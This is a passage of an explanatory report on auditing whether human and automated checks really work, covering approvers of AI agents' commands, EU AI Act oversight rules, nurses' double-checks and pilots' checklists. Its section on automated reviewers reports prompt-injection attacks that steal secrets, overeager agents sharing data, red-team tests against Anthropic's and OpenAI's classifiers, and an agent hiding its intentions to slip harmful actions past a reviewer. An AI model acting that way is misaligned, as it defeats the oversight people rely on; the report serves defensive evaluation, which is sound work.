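The audit needs to record only a video of every screen the approver uses for the agent's work and a log of when each prompt appeared, when the full command became visible, and what the approver answered and when. The video and log must use the same clock. Cameras and body sensors would intrude on people's privacy for little benefit, since neither gaze nor heart data reliably indicated good checking in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

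Recording for several weeks and selecting sessions at random is better than announcing a single day of observation. Approvers then know that any session may be coded but not which one, and they have time to get used to the recorder. The selection should include the later parts of long sessions, when approvers may be paying less attention. The auditor should also select a few spare sessions in case some are unusable. Dissanayake and colleagues excluded two of their 38 post-pilot participants because the software or the recording failed partway through.

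Even a complete screen recording leaves out what the approver already knew. An engineer who wrote a file that morning may not need to open it again. The auditor can show approvers a few clips soon afterwards and ask what they were thinking. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' research, one person noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that five was good enough. On a recording, this would have looked like a missed error. The auditor should record the answers alongside the original codes without replacing them, because people may remember a more careful check than they made.

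### Coding the recordings

The coding scheme can follow the same steps as one for nurses' double-checks. For consequential approvals, three main categories may be enough:

- Inspected. The approver opened the affected file or system before answering.
- Summary only. The full command had appeared, but the approver opened nothing beyond the agent's summary.
- Too early. The approver answered before the full command had appeared on the screen.

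Coders also need an option for cases they can't judge, such as when the approver was using a screen the recorder didn't capture. Coders should count refused prompts separately.

Some of these categories are more certain than others. An approver who answers too early cannot have read the whole command, since nobody can read a 40-line script in two seconds. "Summary only" is less certain, because someone who opened nothing else may still have read the command carefully, and a long delay before the answer would not confirm that they did.

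An inspection must also be relevant to the command being approved. Opening any file in the project would be easy to count but, like the generic checks in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, would prove very little. For a sample of the inspections, coders should therefore note whether what the approver opened could have revealed a problem with the command.

### Who should code

Coders have to understand the commands, so most will be engineers. They should not manage the approvers or work with them every day. An engineer from another team or an outside specialist is a reasonable choice.

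Coders can be primed too, so they should read the command before the agent's summary and should not know whether the action turned out to be harmful. If they know that a command destroyed a database, they will probably judge an approver's brief look at the command more severely.

If there are only a few dozen consequential prompts, two people can each code all of them. When they disagree about what happened, they can rewatch the video, as Dissanayake and colleagues did with the smart-glasses footage when a participant's message or action was unclear. When they disagree about the rules, the organisation can copy the airlines and have two people settle each case, one chosen by management and one by the approvers.

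An AI model could save time by finding the prompts and extracting the clips. Using one to judge whether the checks were performed is riskier, especially if the same model acted as the agent. People should code a random sample themselves and compare their results with the model's before relying on it.

### Protecting approvers

A promise not to punish people, like the one airlines make to crews, is even more important here because a screen recording identifies people and preserves their mistakes exactly. The organisation should agree in writing not to use the recordings for discipline, performance reviews or pay decisions. Someone other than the approvers' managers should keep the recordings, replace names with participant codes, and delete the footage on a fixed date after it has been coded.

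Removing names may not be enough to protect people in a small team, as at a small airline, so managers should get figures only for groups large enough to keep individuals from being identified.

The agreement also needs exceptions, and approvers should be told about them before they consent. A coder who sees an exposed password or damage in progress has to report it, but can usually do so without naming the approver. A court or an accident investigator may demand any surviving recordings, whatever the organisation has promised. Deleting recordings promptly on a schedule set in advance reduces this risk, though the organisation must not delete anything the law requires it to keep.

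### What to report: an example

In this invented example, a company records 24 sessions by 12 engineers. The agent makes 600 requests, and 60 of them, five per engineer, are for actions the company lists as consequential. The engineers approve all 60. Company policy requires them to inspect the affected file or system before each of these approvals.

| What the recording showed | Approvals | Share | Margin of error (percentage points) |
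|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected the affected file or system | 18 | 30% | 16 |
| Read only the agent's summary | 30 | 50% | 17 |
| Approved before the full command was displayed | 12 | 20% | 14 |

The margins are at 95% confidence and assume a correlation of 0.2 between approvals by the same engineer. The formula for repeated observations gives a design effect of 1.8, so the 60 approvals are only as informative as about 33 independent ones.

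A manager can conclude that engineers usually don't make the check that the policy requires, because even at the top of the margin of error, they inspected 46% of the consequential actions. They knew they were being recorded, so their usual rate is probably no higher and may well be lower. If the company has told customers that an engineer reviews every consequential action, it must correct that statement whatever the margin of error, because 12 approvals in the sample came before the engineer could have seen the whole command. The company's ordinary records would not have revealed the problem, because they would have shown only the 60 approvals.

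The manager can't conclude that 42 of the approvals were mistakes, because most of the commands were probably harmless and some of the engineers may have known the files well. The audit also doesn't measure how many dangerous commands the engineers would catch. To measure that, the manager would have to plant some.

The manager also should not rank the engineers. If every engineer inspected 30% of the time, each would still have a 17% chance of making no inspections in five approvals (0.7^5), so about two of the 12 would appear never to check, purely by chance.

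The report should keep consequential approvals separate from routine ones. Suppose the policy requires engineers only to display the full command for the 540 routine requests, and they do so for 500. Combining the two groups gives 518 proper checks out of 600, or 86%, which would hide the company's most serious problem, that engineers properly checked only 18 of the 60 consequential requests.

Separating the consequential requests from the rest also makes the policy realistic. Hossain and colleagues found a median of 39 seconds per decision for one of the more detailed prompts they tested. At that rate, the engineers would need six and a half hours to check all 600 requests, but only 39 minutes to check the 60 consequential ones.

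Along with the results, the company should publish the list of consequential actions, the coding rules and how closely the coders agreed. Readers also need the numbers of people who refused, sessions lost to technical faults, cases the coders couldn't judge and consequential actions that never reached a person.

### What EU law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee AI systems it classes as high-risk. The classification depends on the system's purpose and area of use. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines explain that involving a person doesn't change a system's classification. A company therefore can't avoid these rules by adding an approval prompt.

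The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring an independent double-check in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on a camera with a database. *Article 14*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, bars an organisation from acting on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and it doesn't cover an engineer who approves an ordinary agent's commands.

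The Act requires much less evidence than an observational audit would provide. Under *Article 12*, these systems must log when they were used, which database they searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result, but not what the verifiers looked at. *Recital 73*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says it "could be sufficient" for the system to log the separate verifications automatically. One of the two verifiers may be the system's operator.

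If an operator looks at a match, tells a colleague "that's him", and both click to confirm, the log would show the same two names as if they had compared the faces separately. Neither Article 14 nor the recital specifies whether the second person may know the first one's answer. The operator's remark arguably defeats the purpose of a separate verification, but an inspector with only the log could not detect it.

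*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, postponed the application of these rules to 2 December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by that date are covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists two sets of guidelines that the Commission planned to issue during 2026, one on the high-risk requirements and one on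 the duties of the organisations involved. Neither set seems to have appeared by early December, so organisations still have no official EU method for showing that their human oversight works.

A guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) gives more practical advice, though it is not legally binding and the agency plans to revise it in light of the 2026 changes. The guide calls for a written procedure for the two separate verifications, and for a record of the action the system proposed and the action the person took. Comparing these actions would show how often people overrule the system, but that rate has the same weakness as an approval rate.

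AESIA also recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system produces some wrong outputs to test whether the people overseeing it notice. It limits this mode to test environments, because a planted error in a live system could cause a real error. A company could use the results alongside its recordings, since the test measures whether people can catch an error and the recordings show whether they usually look for one.

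## Acting on what an audit finds

When an audit shows that people are not really performing a required check, the organisation can enforce the rule and train people, redesign the check, require it less often, or automate it. Any of these can raise the compliance rate without catching more errors, so the choice should depend on what went wrong.

### Enforcing the rule and training staff

Training is quick and cheap, and it makes most sense when people don't know what the rule requires. Most of the British children's nurses, for example, could not define a double-check as their hospital did. But there is little evidence that training works. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* covers only four studies of attempts to make nurses double-check more, and two of them relied heavily on records.

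At an American rehabilitation hospital, managers trained staff, put up posters and introduced stickers for the second nurse to sign. The share of insulin doses with a documented double-check rose from 35% to 72% in about four weeks. The stickers made signing easier, so the increase doesn't show how many more checks nurses did. A large Chinese hospital reported 100% compliance with independent double-checks of high-risk drugs from 2013 onwards, based on inspections and nursing records. The records are weak evidence that the checks were done, since observers of surgical checklists have found gaps between what staff signed for and what they did.

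The most convincing improvement came from an American children's hospital, where a second person had to verify infusion pump settings during scans under anaesthesia. Compliance rose from 0% to 90%, and staff caught four wrong settings before the drug reached a patient. The team trained people and sent them weekly results, but it also built the check into the pause before each procedure and into the electronic record. Training may therefore explain only part of the improvement. The Malaysian intensive care unit where calculation checks almost disappeared after a training programme had no extra staff to do the checking.

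*Ensuring Safe Surgery* (Kamal, Seth and colleagues, 2025) describes a before-and-after audit of the surgical checklist at a hospital in Karachi. Trained auditors watched 60 operations in December 2024. The department then presented the results to staff, and its head signed circulars that made the checklist mandatory. When the auditors watched another 60 operations in January and February 2025, average compliance had risen from 58.3% to 78.1%. Compliance on antibiotic timing had risen from 0% to 85%.

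Arranging blood and securing extra access to a vein both fell from 40% to zero. These checks matter only when surgeons expect heavy bleeding, but the percentages are shares of all 60 operations, so the second round may have included fewer such cases. Kamal and colleagues give an average of 86% for the checks before the anaesthetic in the second round, but their figures for the individual items average 68%, slightly below the first round's 70%. Without the two bleeding items, the average rises from 82% in the first round to 95% in the second. Compliance also fell from 38.9% to 33.3% in laparotomies, which open the abdomen and are often emergencies.

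It is unclear whether gains like these last once observation stops. The second Karachi audit ended less than seven weeks after the presentation, and Kamal and colleagues did not examine long-term results. The American pump project lasted about seven months, with feedback throughout. There is reason to doubt that the gains last, since staff in a German intensive care unit returned to their usual use of hand rub as soon as the observer left. A hospital could find out by stopping the reminders, waiting several months and repeating the audit without announcing the dates. A recorder that runs all the time would be an even better test.

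### Redesigning the check

If most people skip the same step, the step itself may be the problem. Dismukes and Berman expected little from telling pilots to follow procedures exactly as written. They proposed changes to the checks instead:

- Name each thing to inspect. On one airline's checklist, "Checked" was the reply for four switches and two indicators. The airline changed the reply to "On and Auto", which Dismukes and Berman considered better but still incomplete. Splitting the item in two would be clearer, but a longer checklist gives pilots more items to miss.
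- Make both people look. When one pilot enters a new altitude, that pilot points to it, and the other reads it aloud and at some airlines points to it too.
- Move checks away from busy moments. One approach checklist required crews to stop halfway and wait until it was time to seat the flight attendants. The airline revised it during the study.
- Accept that some checks will fail. Airlines might do more good by preventing mistakes in setting the altitude than by insisting on the "1,000 feet to go" call.

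Dismukes and Berman did not test these proposals. The closest evidence comes from the mock chemotherapy clinic, where the new checklist helped nurses notice a wrong patient but not a wrong pump setting. A redesign can therefore help people catch one type of error without helping them catch another.

A simple electronic checklist displays the items and keeps the crew's place. A more advanced one also senses the state of the aircraft, so an item turns green once the switch is in the right position, and the pilots can go straight to the items that are still white. Boorman (2001) lists mistakes with paper checklists that an electronic one can prevent. For example, a crew may forget a step that has to wait until later in the flight, so the electronic version automatically adds it to the approach or landing checklist.

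A checklist that uses the aircraft's sensors to confirm items would probably have caught the wrong pressurisation setting on the Helios flight, if it covered that selector. Some items can't be confirmed this way because they depend on events the sensors don't detect, such as the ground crew signalling that they have removed their equipment.

Pilots may also stop looking at the aircraft and look only at the checklist. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, had twelve airline crews fly a simulator to compare a paper checklist with two electronic ones. One electronic checklist required the crew to acknowledge every item, while the other marked items as complete automatically. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, concluded from a similar comparison that crews who rely on the checklist's display gather less information themselves and may make dangerous errors.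 A pilot who accepts a green line without looking at the switch is much like a nurse who hears the dose from a colleague before checking it.

Airlines can reduce this risk by testing for it. Dismukes and Berman suggest that simulator instructors introduce faults that a careful check should reveal, or quietly ask one pilot to make a mistake and see whether the other notices.

### Requiring fewer checks

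Hospitals tend to add double-checks and rarely remove them. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts. All required a double-check for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids. 78% required one for all medicines given to children, and 77% for intravenous medicines. Although 63% required the check to be independent, only 26% explained how to do this or why independence matters. The researchers suspect that trusts start requiring a double-check for a drug after an error with it, without testing whether a second nurse would have helped.

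A shorter list would give nurses more time for each check. ISMP recommends selective use for this reason, and argues in PSQH that a few checks at the most vulnerable points will probably work better than many everywhere. This is plausible but mostly untested, because only two of the studies in the review ISMP discusses looked at selective checking. *Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey, found that units detected errors better when they double-checked the preparation of high-risk drugs only, but those units may have differed in other ways.

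The main danger is that a hospital will remove a check that was preventing rare but serious errors. A check may also have a second purpose. For example, two signatures for opioids help prevent theft, and Halligan and colleagues point out that nurses may find a colleague's check reassuring even if it catches few errors.

England's National Health Service (NHS) is now testing whether wards can replace routine double-checks with single ones. In *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol*, Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026) plan to include six wards or services in three trusts and exclude cancer and blood-disease units. The electronic system will stop asking for a second signature for the agreed medicines. Nurses will learn a standard way to check alone. Newly qualified or temporary staff can use a "supported single check", in which the nurse prepares and checks the medicine but asks a colleague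 about one difficult part, such as a calculation.

Before and after the change, research nurses will watch medicines being given and compare what they see with the patients' charts. They will also record whether nurses keep double-checking by choice, which is one way the change could fail. Before a ward switches, its manager must confirm that the instructions are on display, the electronic system is ready and staff know about the change.

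The study appears to have started on time. In August, the clinical study registry ISRCTN (2026) listed it as not yet recruiting, with the first participants due on 1 September. *SAM-I Feasibility Study*, a page from NIHR, the public body that funds the research, now describes it as under way. The page gives September 2027 as the end date, while the registry gives April 2028. Neither has any results yet.

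Even good results will not establish that single-checking is safe. Fylan and colleagues expect to observe about 30 doses per ward that need a double-check before the change and about 30 per ward that no longer need one afterwards, or roughly 180 in each period. If 10% of doses had errors, the change in the error rate would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, even if every observation were independent. The researchers are testing whether the method is practical. They also need to decide how large an increase in errors would be unacceptable, so that a later randomised trial can test for it.

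### Handing the check to a machine

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired or need to find a free colleague. The case for automating review is strongest for approval prompts, since Anthropic's classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did. A log can show whether the automated reviewer ran, so the auditor can concentrate on which actions were never sent to it and which harmful ones it allowed.

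Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, where the automated reviewer does not examine them. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so a person had three decisions to make instead of 720.

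In OpenAI's tests with artificial cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent went too far, for example by transferring data the user had not meant to share. It refused 99.3% of attacks that used hidden instructions to steal secrets, upload files or run an attacker's code. That rate fell to 90.2% when the tests also included attacks that deleted or altered data, although OpenAI considers many of the additional misses minor. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security. Testers misled it, and an agent that hides its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

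Anthropic had an outside company, Apollo Research, attack its classifier. Apollo shared some of its successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were deliberately difficult, so 7% is not an estimate of how often the classifier misses harmful actions in ordinary work.

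Another outside test is less informative about the classifier. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack three Claude models with hidden instructions, and no attack succeeded in auto mode. But with the permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average, so the models resisted nearly all of them on their own.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. This is sensible only if reviewers examine each change before approving it. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught very few of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Reviewers of live changes therefore need enough time and a direct view of the affected system.

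The same applies when an automated check hands decisions back to a person. Claude Code returns to manual approval after its classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. By then the person may have been doing something else for an hour, and the agent has just attempted several actions that were flagged as dangerous. Someone who clicks "yes" out of habit could undo the classifier's protection. People supervising OpenAI's web agent, however, looked carefully at its confirmation requests, which were rare.

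The companies that make the automated reviewers currently do most of the auditing themselves or choose who does it. An organisation that relies on an automated reviewer should also run its own tests. Reading a random sample of approved actions is useful but will often miss rare failures. If one approved action in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no harmful actions. The organisation should therefore sample consequential actions more heavily and plant dangerous requests in a test environment. The people who grade the sample should not know what the reviewer decided.

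These tests also go out of date. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published its comparison of the two products, and Anthropic acknowledged that this could change the results. An organisation should repeat its tests whenever the supplier changes the reviewer's model or rules.

### Choosing a response

The choice depends on the fault that the audit found and on the harm that a missed error could do:

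| What the audit found | A miss could cause serious or permanent harm | A miss would do little harm or be easy to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| People skip the check | Provide the time and people for it, or build it into the work so that nobody can continue without it | Stop requiring it |
| The first person primes the second | Keep the first person's answer hidden until the second has finished | Let one person check and ask for help when unsure |
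| The check comes too late | Block the action until the check is complete | Check a sample of the work afterwards |
| People perform it properly but miss errors | Find a different check for that error, and keep the old one until tests show that the new one works | Stop requiring it |

Before using the table, the organisation should rule out silent checks and late signatures, which can look like faults in the check itself. Someone should then try to do the check properly during a normal shift. If there isn't enough time or a second person is hard to find, as nurses often report, training will not solve the problem. If the check is possible but people have misunderstood the rule, training is the obvious first step for any of the faults except the last.

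Rough arithmetic can help with the next decision. Suppose one dose in 500 has a serious error, and a double-check takes 6.4 minutes and catches 40% of those errors. Nurses would then do 1,250 checks, taking about 133 hours, for each error they catch. If an independent check took as long but caught 90%, the figure would fall to about 59 hours. The hospital can compare those hours with the harm the error would do and with other uses of a nurse's time. It should count only the errors that no later safeguard would catch.

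The invented company whose engineers approved 60 consequential actions has two problems to fix. To stop engineers approving too early, it could keep the "approve" button inactive until the full command has appeared. For engineers who open only the agent's summary, the prompt could show the affected files before the summary. Neither change guarantees that anyone will read what is on the screen, so the company should repeat the audit and also test the engineers with planted commands.

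If the law requires a check, the organisation can't drop it, but it can improve how people do the check, or take the audit results to the regulator and ask for a change.

### Why punishing people spoils the next audit

An audit that finds skipped checks also identifies the people who skipped them, and a manager may want to discipline those people. Discipline can make the next audit look better without making the work safer. Suppose half of a ward's 100 nurses perform 90% of their required checks and the other half perform 30%. If auditors observe everyone equally, they will find 60% compliance. The manager disciplines a few people, and half of the less careful nurses refuse to take part in the next audit. The observed rate rises to 70%, although nobody has changed how they work.

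Nurses who do take part have more reason to perform for the observer, and colleagues who act as observers may hesitate to record a fault that could get someone fired. On ordinary days, the safest thing for a nurse to do is make sure every box is signed. The hospital then can't tell whether the check was skipped because of carelessness, a bad rule or a lack of staff.

Staff may also keep doing a useless check out of fear. *Single and Safe Intervention for MEDication administration (SaSI-MEDs)* (Halligan, 2025) notes that nurses who are newly qualified, trained abroad or from an ethnic minority may be more anxious about giving up double-checks, because they face more disciplinary action after incidents. For the NHS study, Fylan and colleagues therefore require hospital leaders to commit to a no-blame culture if something goes wrong during a single check. Nurses can refuse to be observed without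 giving a reason.

An organisation should still investigate fabricated records and deliberate harm, but it should do so separately, using evidence from outside the audit wherever possible.
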